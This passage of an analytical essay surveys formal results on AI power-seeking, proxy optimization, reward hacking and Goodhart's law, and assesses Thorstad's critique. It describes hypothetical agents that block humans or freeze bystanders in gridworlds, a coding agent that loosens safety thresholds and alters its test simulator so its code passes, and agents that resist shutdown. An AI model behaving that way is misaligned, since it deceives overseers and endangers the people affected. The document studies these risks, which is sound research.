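Thorstad argues that this work shifts the question to a familiar one about moral trade-offs, because its main premises concern what an agent is willing to sacrifice for gains elsewhere. He thinks instrumental convergence contributes little to the answer. This criticism is fair if the theorems are supposed to show that advanced AI will sacrifice people. The theorems are more useful for showing that an agent's indifference doesn't protect anyone, and how much concern for a region is enough to keep the agent from stripping it of resources. The agent has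 to value what it would destroy more than what the resources would achieve elsewhere.

The model has no second agent. People appear only as something located in a region, so the model can't represent them defending themselves, bargaining or adapting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume an agent that finds the best plan, which they recognize is unrealistic.

### Human and machine POWER in gridworlds

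In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) calculated POWER for a simulated human and a simulated AI that share a grid and have their own goals. For each pair of goals, the human first learns an optimal policy while the AI moves at random. The human's policy then stays fixed while the AI learns the best response to it. This reflects their assumption that powerful AI systems will learn much faster than people. The AI's POWER is what it achieves on average over many pairs of goals. The human's POWER is what the human's fixed policies achieve on average once the AI has learned its best responses.

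The first experiment used a three-by-three grid in which the agents, a human and an AI, could pass through each other. Each agent could be in any of the nine squares, so there were 81 joint states. When the agents always had the same goal, they had equal POWER in each state. The human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because the AI could make better use of the central position on the human's behalf.

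When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the human's and the AI's POWER across the 81 states was about −0.5. States that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less, which Harris and Suo call misalignment by default. They then gave the agents identical goals with probability ρ and unrelated goals otherwise, much as in the three-outcome game. The correlation rose to zero when ρ was about 0.2.

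Agents with unrelated goals conflict here, even though neither can block the other, because each goal gives a random reward to every joint state, so each agent's reward depends on the other's position as well as its own. If each agent's reward depended only on its own square, the AI could not affect the human's rewards on this grid, and the human's POWER would not depend on the AI's position. The experiment therefore assumes from the start that each agent can disturb the other's objective.

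The next environment was a maze with 31 squares and 961 joint states, and the agents' goals were again unrelated. Harris and Suo compared a version in which the agents could occupy the same square to one in which they could not, and so could block each other's way.

| Discount rate | Correlation when agents can share a square | Correlation when they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
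| γ = 0.99 (farsighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The conflict between short-sighted agents was milder when a rule against sharing a square let them block each other. Both have fewer moves when side by side, so they share an interest in staying apart. In one state with the AI next to the human, the rule lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640.

For farsighted agents, blocking made the conflict worse. The AI had the most POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps away from being able to block the exit. The human's POWER was much lower in those states than in otherwise similar ones. The AI probably benefits because a human stuck in the corridor can do little to disturb the joint states the AI prefers. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, probably because the AI needs a few steps to get into position before it benefits from blocking.

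These results show that goals can be unrelated while the positions that help achieve them are opposed. But a correlation across states weights every state equally, even those the agents would never visit. It also doesn't measure how much the human loses when the AI pursues its goal. The fixed policies also put the human at a disadvantage, since a person who noticed what the AI was doing could stay out of the corridor.

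### Helpers and bystanders

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of a trained assistant with a baseline. The assistant helps one simulated user on a five-by-five grid, while a bystander pursues its own goals there. Walls and movable boxes can get in the way. The user and the bystander each plan a path to a goal square, earn a reward of 1 when they arrive and then receive a new goal. The assistant is trained without regard to the bystander's interests.

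Yang and colleagues trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to help with the goal it inferred from the user's behaviour. They count an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over the episode than it would with an assistant that acts at random. They measured empowerment by how much the bystander's action affects its position three steps later. Their estimate assumes that everyone else moves at random during those steps, so it captures the obstacles an assistant has left behind better than it captures what the assistant would do next.

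They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
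| move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Both columns use the same layouts, so the differences within a row come from what the assistant learned to do. These differences were small and not statistically significant for the two weaker assistants, and large for the two stronger ones. The results don't show that more capable assistants do more harm. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, and may more often find one that leaves the bystander alone.

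The assistants harmed bystanders in different ways. Some that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Others arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. But the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, which gives the assistant less reason to stop the bystander.

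In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. An assistant that could move any box learned to leave that one where it was, since freeing the bystander never helped the user. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box. If the baseline were an assistant that does nothing, the bystander would not have lost anything. It would be more natural to say that the assistant failed to help.

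Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose overall. Consider the actions that increase the user's empowerment and cost the bystander at least δ. Let η (eta) be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the random one, with later actions discounted, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else that differs. The bystander loses if:

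ηδ > ε

For example, if the assistant takes 20 extra actions of this kind and the bystander loses 0.1 bits from each, the bystander loses 2 bits in total. If it gains at most 1.5 bits from other changes, it ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. This result follows almost directly from the condition, which already assumes that losses exceed gains. We need the experiments to learn how often that happens.

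The experiments show that an assistant with no hostile goal can reduce a third party's influence by helping its user. The percentages don't measure how common this would be outside such grids, because the layouts always started the user where boxes could trap them. This gave the assistant useful work to do in a cramped space, where helping one agent is especially likely to obstruct another.

As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used another 110 layouts, in which an agent had to pick up a key before its goal would give a reward. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander's reward rose, but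 the user's reward fell significantly.

The three-outcome game shows why such a trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose the machine now acts for a user who wants X, the human is a bystander who wants Y, and the two goals are unrelated. If the machine chooses the outcome with the highest X, the user gets 0.75 on average and the bystander gets 0.5. If it chooses the outcome with the highest sum of X and Y, each gets 0.675 on average. The bystander gains more than the user loses, but the user has a reason to prefer a machine that considers only X.

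Equal weights are also only one possible choice, and Yang and colleagues know of no objective way to decide whose empowerment should count for more. An assistant with many bystanders would also need to know what each of them can do, which may be unrealistic. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, propose a remedy for a different situation, in which all the agents work on a common task. Training for task reward alone can concentrate power in one agent, whose failure or hostility could then ruin the results for the whole team. Their training therefore explicitly discourages the concentration of power. This protects a team against its own members, but someone would still need to include bystanders' interests in the objective.

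## When optimizing a proxy makes the true objective fall

Separate theorems, which do not rely on power, address the strong claim that optimizing X lowers the actual value of Y. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) note in *Misalignment or misuse?* that one argument of this kind reaches catastrophic risk without relying on instrumental convergence. In these theorems, X is a proxy chosen because it is related to Y, so optimizing X often raises Y somewhat at first, and the theorems concern what happens as the agent continues. The conclusion depends heavily on whether the final value of Y is compared with its starting value or with its highest value along the way.

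### Leaving out something people care about

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

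The true objective is a utility function U that rises with every attribute. The cost of a state also rises with every attribute and can't exceed a fixed limit. Each attribute has a lower bound. The robot can take any route that changes the state gradually and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest achievable value.

Two attributes are enough to see what happens. Let a and b be the shares of a limited resource that go to two things people want:

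U = ln a + ln b, with a + b ≤ 1

The proxy counts only a.

| State | a | b | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.2 | 0.2 | −3.22 |
| the robot has used up the spare resources | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.83 |
| the robot has taken most of b as well | 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.62 |
| best possible state | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 |

At the start, 60% of the resource is idle, so the robot can increase a without reducing b, and U rises. After that, it can increase a only by reducing b. Each halving of b lowers U by 0.69, while the offsetting gain from increasing a shrinks towards zero. U drops below its starting level once a passes 0.958.

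Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the state converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If b were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little more to increase a. This needn't be bad, since people might care so little about b that its minimum is the right amount.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which utility becomes arbitrarily low. For every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be *compact*, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any direction therefore makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must also be able to fall far enough.

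The example meets the first condition if we treat ln a and ln b as the attributes. Among feasible states with utility U of at least −3.22, the highest a is 0.958, so U must be below −3.22 once a robot pushes a past 0.958, whichever route it takes. The same reasoning works at every utility level. For example, U is below −10 once a exceeds 0.99996. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, conversely, if the set of feasible states at or above some utility level is not compact, there is a proxy that a robot can maximize while utility keeps returning to at least that level.

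The compactness condition tends to hold when returns diminish, so that each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility. The assumption that increasing any attribute always uses resources is more questionable. It implies that, at the resource limit, one attribute can improve only if another gets worse. But a farmer who maximizes the wheat harvest over many years has to look after the soil, even if the proxy doesn't mention soil, and a model in which soil only competes with wheat leaves this out.

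The weak claim fails in this model. The robot only moves resources around, so a person who takes over at (0.99, 0.01) can still move to (0.5, 0.5). A farsighted person can therefore attain the same utility as at the start, although actual utility has fallen sharply. In the three-outcome game, by contrast, attainable Y fell, but expected actual Y was unchanged when nobody would otherwise have optimized it.

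The damage is reversible here, so the remedies are fairly simple. If the robot has to keep b at 0.2, it stops at (0.8, 0.2), where utility is higher than at the start. If people can also change the proxy, they can then tell the robot to increase b instead, and utility rises until the shares are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that this process converges to the best possible state if the proxy always covers the attributes that people currently value most and least per unit of resources used, and the robot leaves the other attributes unchanged.

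This requires people to know how much they value each attribute at every stage, which is much of what they could not specify in the first place. They must also remain able to change the proxy. If the robot prevented them from changing it, the weak claim would also be true, and the fall in utility would be permanent.

### Neth's critique

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

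The theorem is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that utility falls below its starting level. If b can't go below 0.05 in our example, the robot ends at (0.95, 0.05), where U is −3.05, slightly higher than the −3.22 at the start. The theorem implies only that utility would end up lower than it started if the lower bound were low enough.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. With such a function, every feasible state meets a low enough utility threshold, and the set of these states extends downward without limit. Yet the same failure can still occur. The product ab ranks all states in the same order as ln a + ln b, but it can't fall below zero. As the robot proceeds, the product goes from 0.04 to 0.16 and then to 0.0099. Changing the utility scale while keeping the same ranking can therefore change whether utility becomes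 arbitrarily low, but not whether the robot ends up in a worse state than it started in.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state that is best for true utility, some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some missing attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every affordable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the start.

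Given the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that optimizing the proxy doesn't lead to the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it eventually leads to a state worse than the starting state. The example satisfies only Minimal Balance when the lower bound on b is 0.05, but satisfies both conditions when the bound is 0.01.

Neth measures the loss against two baselines, one for each condition. If the robot ends at (0.99, 0.01), utility is 3.23 lower than in the best possible state and 1.40 lower than at the start. The 3.23 difference is the most utility it would be worth giving up to find and maximize the true utility function instead of the proxy.

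In the website example, whether optimizing the proxy lowers utility depends on the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the squares of the site's four attributes add up to at most 100, and define utility as the sum of the attributes. Suppose no attribute can be negative and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement. Optimizing the proxy brings those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a utility of about 14.1. That is a loss for a site that started with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, since its utility was 16, but a gain for a site that started with 3 of each attribute and a utility of 12.

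Neth's conditions are an improvement, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. If losing all of b would be worse than the present, we need only the first theorem to conclude that a robot that takes all of b makes things worse. Still, the condition is useful because we can ask whether it holds in particular cases. It seems plausible for clean air and less so for the number of fax machines. Neth also stresses that these are long-run results. They don't establish how soon utility starts to fall, or whether the robot would get that far.

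### Proxies that can lower the true reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy omits part of the true objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask whether any imperfect proxy is safe in a Markov decision process. They call a proxy and a true reward function *hackable* if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Switching from one policy to the other then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such policies exist, the two reward functions are *unhackable*.

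Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three equally, so each clean room is worth 1.

| Rewards in the proxy (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Can the proxy prefer a worse result? |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 0, 0 | yes: it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |

So leaving something out is sometimes safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but the same omission can make the proxy hackable if the robot can also act at random. Under the proxy that omits the kitchen, a 50% chance of cleaning the attic is worth 0.5 and cleaning the kitchen is worth 0. The owner values them at 0.5 and 1. The proxy is therefore hackable, because switching from cleaning the kitchen to a 50% chance of cleaning the attic raises the proxy's value and lowers the owner's.

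This happens because a policy's value is linear in the discounted visit counts that we used to calculate POWER. If one policy is a 55–45 mixture of two others, its value is the same mixture of their values.

Suppose the true rewards of candy, chocolate and a hug are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. Both reward functions rank the three in the same order. But a gamble that gives candy with probability 0.55 and otherwise a hug has an expected reward of 0.55 under both, which is better than the chocolate's proxy reward of 0.5 and worse than its true reward of 0.6. Such a gamble exists unless the chocolate's reward is at exactly the same point between the best and worst outcomes under both reward functions.

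Skalse and colleagues prove this for every finite MDP. If we allow all policies, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if we allow only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because a little room for variation is enough to construct the gamble. If there are only finitely many policies, however, every reward function has an unhackable partner that neither ranks the policies identically nor gives them all the same value.

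These results concern whether the true reward *can* decrease, which is a much weaker claim than that it *will*. In the gamble example, the pair is hackable, yet an agent that fully optimizes the proxy takes the candy, which is also the best outcome under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also point out that the definition counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing proxy would give a low score to a policy that solves climate change without washing any dishes, but a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

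The theorem is mainly useful as a reason to doubt that we can find a simple proxy to optimize without further precautions. To predict whether the true objective will fall, we need to know where optimization starts and which direction it takes.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Machine learning researchers often see performance improve and then deteriorate as training continues. The strong version of Goodhart's law, as it is sometimes called, claims that when a measure is optimized effectively, the thing it was designed to measure gets worse. The ordinary law implies only that the measure stops being a good guide. The standard example of the strong version is overfitting, in which a model's error on its training data keeps falling while its error on new data starts to rise.

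Optimizing a proxy does not always make the true objective fall. Suppose we fit a curve to ten data points. A model with four parameters may follow the trend smoothly, while one with ten may pass through every point but swing wildly in between. One with 10,000 parameters can pass through every point and still be smooth. Here the proxy is fitting the points and the true objective is following the trend, and more capacity to optimize the proxy first hurts the true objective and then helps it.

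*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically when optimizing a proxy in an MDP first raises the true objective and then lowers it. Each policy's visit counts define a point in space. The points for all policies form a solid with flat sides, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. Because value is linear in visit counts, each reward function corresponds to a direction, and optimizing it means moving as far as possible through the solid in that direction.

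When an agent chooses directly between candy, chocolate and a hug, the solid is a triangle. Each corner stands for one certain outcome, and the centre stands for a random choice. Suppose the proxy rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the true rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0. An agent that starts at the centre and always moves in the direction in which the proxy increases fastest takes the following path:

| Point on the path | Chance of candy | Chance of chocolate | Chance of a hug | Proxy | True reward |
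|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| edge of the triangle | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| candy corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

On the first stretch, the agent moves away from the hug, which both reward functions rank last. The true reward is sure to rise here if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, and it is 34 degrees. At the edge, the chance of a hug is zero and the agent has to turn. As the agent then moves towards the candy corner, the proxy reward still rises a little, but the true reward falls.

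In a larger environment, the optimization path may turn many times. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly for the distance covered, so the path is less and less aligned with the proxy's direction. This makes the true reward more likely to fall, which is why any drop tends to come late in optimization.

The true reward in this example still ends above its starting level, at 0.60, up from 0.53. If candy's true value were only 0.4, the true reward would rise from 0.47 to 0.67 and then fall to 0.40, which is worse than a random choice. The true reward falls from its peak in both cases, but only the second case supports the strong claim when the baseline is a random choice.

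Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such falls are in small simulated environments, including grids, randomly generated MDPs and branching trees. They drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies closer to or further from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases.

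That figure includes small drops, and it doesn't show how often the true reward ended below its starting level. It also depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, which matters because a designer's mistakes are unlikely to resemble a blend with a random reward function. The experiments show that such falls are common in ordinary MDPs even when nobody sets out to cause them, but not how often they would occur in practice.

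The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose we know that the true reward's direction is at most an angle θ (theta) from the proxy's. We stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

We first remove any part of the rewards that is the same for all policies, then compare their directions and lengths. Once the inequality holds, the return under at least one reward function within the angle θ would fall if the agent continued optimizing the proxy.

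In the triangle, the proxy gains 0.75 per unit of distance on the first stretch, the length of its reward vector, and 0.14 along the edge. The ratio is 0.19, the sine of about 11 degrees. A designer who thinks the angle could be as large as 35 degrees therefore stops the agent when it reaches the edge, where the true reward is highest, while one who wrongly believes the angle is at most 10 degrees lets the agent continue.

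The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It is cautious because it guards against a fall for every reward function within the angle, including many for which continuing would have been better. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule also requires a reliable bound on θ, which a designer can estimate only with an independent way to check the true reward.

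### Errors with heavy tails

A proxy can also go wrong because it measures the true objective with error. Suppose the proxy X is the sum of the true objective Y and an independent error. Optimizing X could then mean accepting only outputs for which X is above some threshold.

How well this works depends mostly on how quickly the probability of a large error falls as its size grows. The error is *heavy-tailed* if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* if it falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a normal distribution.

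In this example, Y has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the last column, one output in a thousand also receives 100 extra points by mistake. This only crudely imitates a heavy tail, but it behaves like one at the thresholds shown.

| Threshold for the proxy | Average Y with no error | Average Y with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.52 |
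| 2 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5.19 | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 2, most accepted outputs are good. At a threshold of 5, good outputs are so much rarer than mistakes that nearly all accepted outputs are mistakes and are only average in quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the error is independent of Y and has a sufficiently heavier tail than Y, average Y returns to its original level as the threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of Y but its tail is lighter than any exponential, and Y has no upper limit, average Y grows without limit. An imperfect proxy can therefore be safe to optimize as hard as we like. For example, if Y and the error are both standard normal, outputs with a score of 10 have an average Y of 5, and outputs with a score of 20 have an average Y of 10.

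Even in the heavy-tailed case, average Y never falls below its level without selection, so the strong claim is false here if the baseline is no optimization. If the error is independent, a higher Y can only improve an output's chance of passing the threshold, so selection can't favour outputs with low Y. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to the loss of all the gains.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. A reward model learns to predict people's judgements, and training then pushes the language model towards outputs with a high predicted reward. To limit the damage from errors, developers penalize the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. They usually measure the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become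 more different.

This penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. A language model could behave normally except for one output in 10,000 that receives a reward of a million by mistake, which would add 100 to its average reward. With a heavy tail, such outputs already aren't extremely rare, so making them slightly more common hardly changes the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a divergence close to zero, while their true utility is no better than at the start. They note that training wouldn't necessarily find these policies.

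Kwa and colleagues also examined two openly available reward models and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails. This is puzzling because a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true performance declines when developers optimize a learned reward model too hard. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the reward model's errors are not independent of output quality. For instance, people may also dislike the outputs that exploit a flaw in the reward model.

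The independence assumption is hard to relax. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, Y is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 when Y is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. If the error's variance is large enough, almost all of the highest scores come from mediocre outputs, those with Y between −1 and 1. As the threshold rises, the average Y of the outputs that pass should tend to 1, because the best of these mediocre outputs still pass most often. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but in either case the average doesn't grow without limit. Making the error smaller for the best outputs has therefore removed the benefit of hard optimization.

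El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimizing too hard is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Neither law concerns attainable utility, so they differ from the weak and strong claims about X and Y. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the transition from the weak law to the strong one. As the error's tail grows heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring cases falls to zero and then becomes negative. In the table, this happens after a threshold of 2, when stricter selection starts to lower average Y. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work by dropping the assumption that the error is independent of the goal.

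### How much a designer would have to specify

A more recent theorem does cover outcomes worse than doing nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. The paper compares the agent's performance with two reference points.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophic performance using two reference levels. The first is the best that a policy can do without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, so the world stays roughly as good as it was. The second is the result of competently maximizing a reward function unrelated to the true one. A highly capable robot with random goals might rearrange the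 world into something unrecognizable. They assume that the second level is much worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two.

They then ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. Rewards range from −1 to 1. Let s be the safety threshold and let m be the average true reward from maximizing an unrelated reward function, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. Then:

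bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [s log₂(s/m) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − m))]

The expression in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The proxy has to cover many safe outcomes because the agent may be unable to reach any particular one.

With s = 0.5 and m = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. If p is 10⁻¹⁵, it needs about 290 terabytes. So the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe proxy is impractical. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is enormous, because they define an outcome as a complete record of everything an agent will observe. One such record might take terabytes to specify, and a designer might need millions or billions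 of them.

This argument assumes that the reward of one outcome carries no information about the reward of any other. But people who know that one blackout is bad can infer that others are too. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, with p now the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are all achievable in the same environments, which seems doubtful. No operator can guarantee one exact sequence of log entries from a power grid, but it is much easier to guarantee some sequence in which the lights stay on.

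Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The proxy improves while the risk of a major blackout grows. Designers could rule out this trick once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues worry that there are too many others to list in advance.

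They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, there is a proxy containing as little information as we like that makes the agent do better than an uninformed policy, provided the agent optimizes it weakly enough. As in the two-attribute example, moderate optimization can help even when unlimited optimization is disastrous. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and level of optimization exist, and a designer would still have to find them.

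### Where the symmetry argument stops applying

In all these cases, the proxy and the true objective agree over some range, and the easiest ways to raise the proxy often raise the true objective too. Once the agent has used these up, it can raise the proxy further only in ways that lower the true objective or leave it unchanged. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the spare resources run out, in an MDP the path reaches the edge of the set of possible policies, and with heavy-tailed errors large mistakes become more common than very good outputs. None of this requires a second agent or a struggle for control.

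SoerenMind's symmetry argument, that Y is as likely to rise as to fall, covers only objectives unrelated to X. A proxy is related to Y, and that relation alone tends to make Y rise. We can split the true reward in an MDP into a part that points in the same direction as the proxy and a part at right angles to it. Optimizing the proxy raises the first part. If the second part is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, its changes cancel on average, as in the original argument. For example, averaged over all true rewards at 48 degrees from the proxy, optimizing the proxy raises the true reward compared with a random choice, although some of these rewards fall.

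An imperfect proxy therefore makes Y likely to fall below its starting level only if the part of Y that the proxy misses is better at the start than it would be in a typical state with a high proxy score. This holds in the two-attribute example because b starts well above its minimum, people want more of it, and it uses resources that could go to a. If people were equally likely to want less of b, the robot's effect on that part of their utility would average out to zero. Actual Balance makes the same kind of assumption directly, and Marklund and colleagues make it when they suppose that an agent that accomplishes nothing leaves the world in a much better state than one that pursues arbitrary goals.

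SoerenMind's example of the number of happy people is one such case, because a large, arbitrary change to a world that people have long worked to improve is more likely to undo their work than add to it.

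## Judging what the theorems say about real AI systems

The theorems about POWER are a leading formal argument that advanced AI systems will seek the power to undo what people have built. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad sets out what the argument would have to show and where he thinks it fails.

He starts from a chain of claims by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this chain, powerful AI agents become possible and affordable by 2070, and there are strong incentives to build them. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some misaligned systems seek power over people, and this grows until humanity as a whole is disempowered, resulting in an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence is supposed to support the middle of the chain, because it is hard to find a useful goal that gives an agent no reason to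 seek power.

### Three claims about power

Thorstad argues that the chain of argument needs three claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that things like power and survival help with many goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would pursue these things. The third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

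In people, Goal Pursuit does not imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, but hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most of us would find world domination unappealing even if we expected to achieve it.

The theorems support the three claims to very different degrees. Proposition 6.6 is a precise version of Goal Realization, since it shows that states with more options tend to have more POWER. The results about optimality probability lead to Goal Pursuit if we also assume that real agents behave roughly like optimal policies and that their goals are fairly typical members of an orbit. The theorems don't directly support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The models contain no people who could lose power. An optimal policy also takes the better option however small the difference, so counting goals doesn't measure how much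 an agent would sacrifice for power.

### Premise shifting

Turner and colleagues prove that agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that farsighted agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad objects that the proven result supports a different premise from the one in dispute, a move he calls premise shifting. Shutdown avoidance is relevant to the suggestion that we could switch off a system that tried to disempower us, but that suggestion assumes the system is already doing something catastrophic, which is what the disputed premise, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, was supposed to establish.

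A defender might argue that an agent keeps the most options open by taking as many resources as possible, partly so that people cannot use them to interfere. Thorstad answers, following Gallow, that disempowering people may also close off options because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. And a defender cannot simply say that seeking POWER is dangerous in itself, because an agent that wants to save the whales has reason to seek it too.

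I think the objection is correct about what the theorems prove, but it understates the importance of the result about shutdown. An off switch protects people against harmful goals of every kind, including ones nobody anticipated. If one system in 100 has a harmful goal, and operators switch off 99% of those systems in time, harm occurs in one case in 10,000. If the harmful systems all resist shutdown successfully, that rises to one in 100. So a reason to doubt the off switch is a reason for more concern, even if it isn't evidence about how common harmful goals are.

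Resisting shutdown also takes some power from people, because it removes their final say over the system. How much power they lose depends on what the agent has to do to stay on. Thorstad accepts that the argument would extend to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown. An agent with an easier way to stay on would not have this reason to disempower humanity.

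A separate result by Benson-Tilsen and Soares supports the step from options to resources. They proved that an agent indifferent to a region will strip it of resources that are useful elsewhere. But they assumed the indifference, and much of Thorstad's disagreement is about whether advanced AI would be indifferent to people.

### The motivational inertness of reassigned rewards

The theorems compare an agent's goal with other goals that assign the same rewards to different states. Thorstad objects that these comparisons are *motivationally inert*, because an agent acts on the rewards it has and is not influenced by how it would act if they were rearranged.

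His example is the environment that he adapted to make Dreamland. Its eight states are shutdown, the start, and an entrance and two inner states in each of two rooms. The rewards below follow that order, with the left-hand room first.

| Rewards | What a farsighted agent does |
|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) | shuts down |
| (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1) | goes left |
| (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3) | goes right |

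These eight numbers can be arranged in 1,680 ways. By my count, shutdown is the single best ending for a very farsighted agent in 321 (19%) of them.

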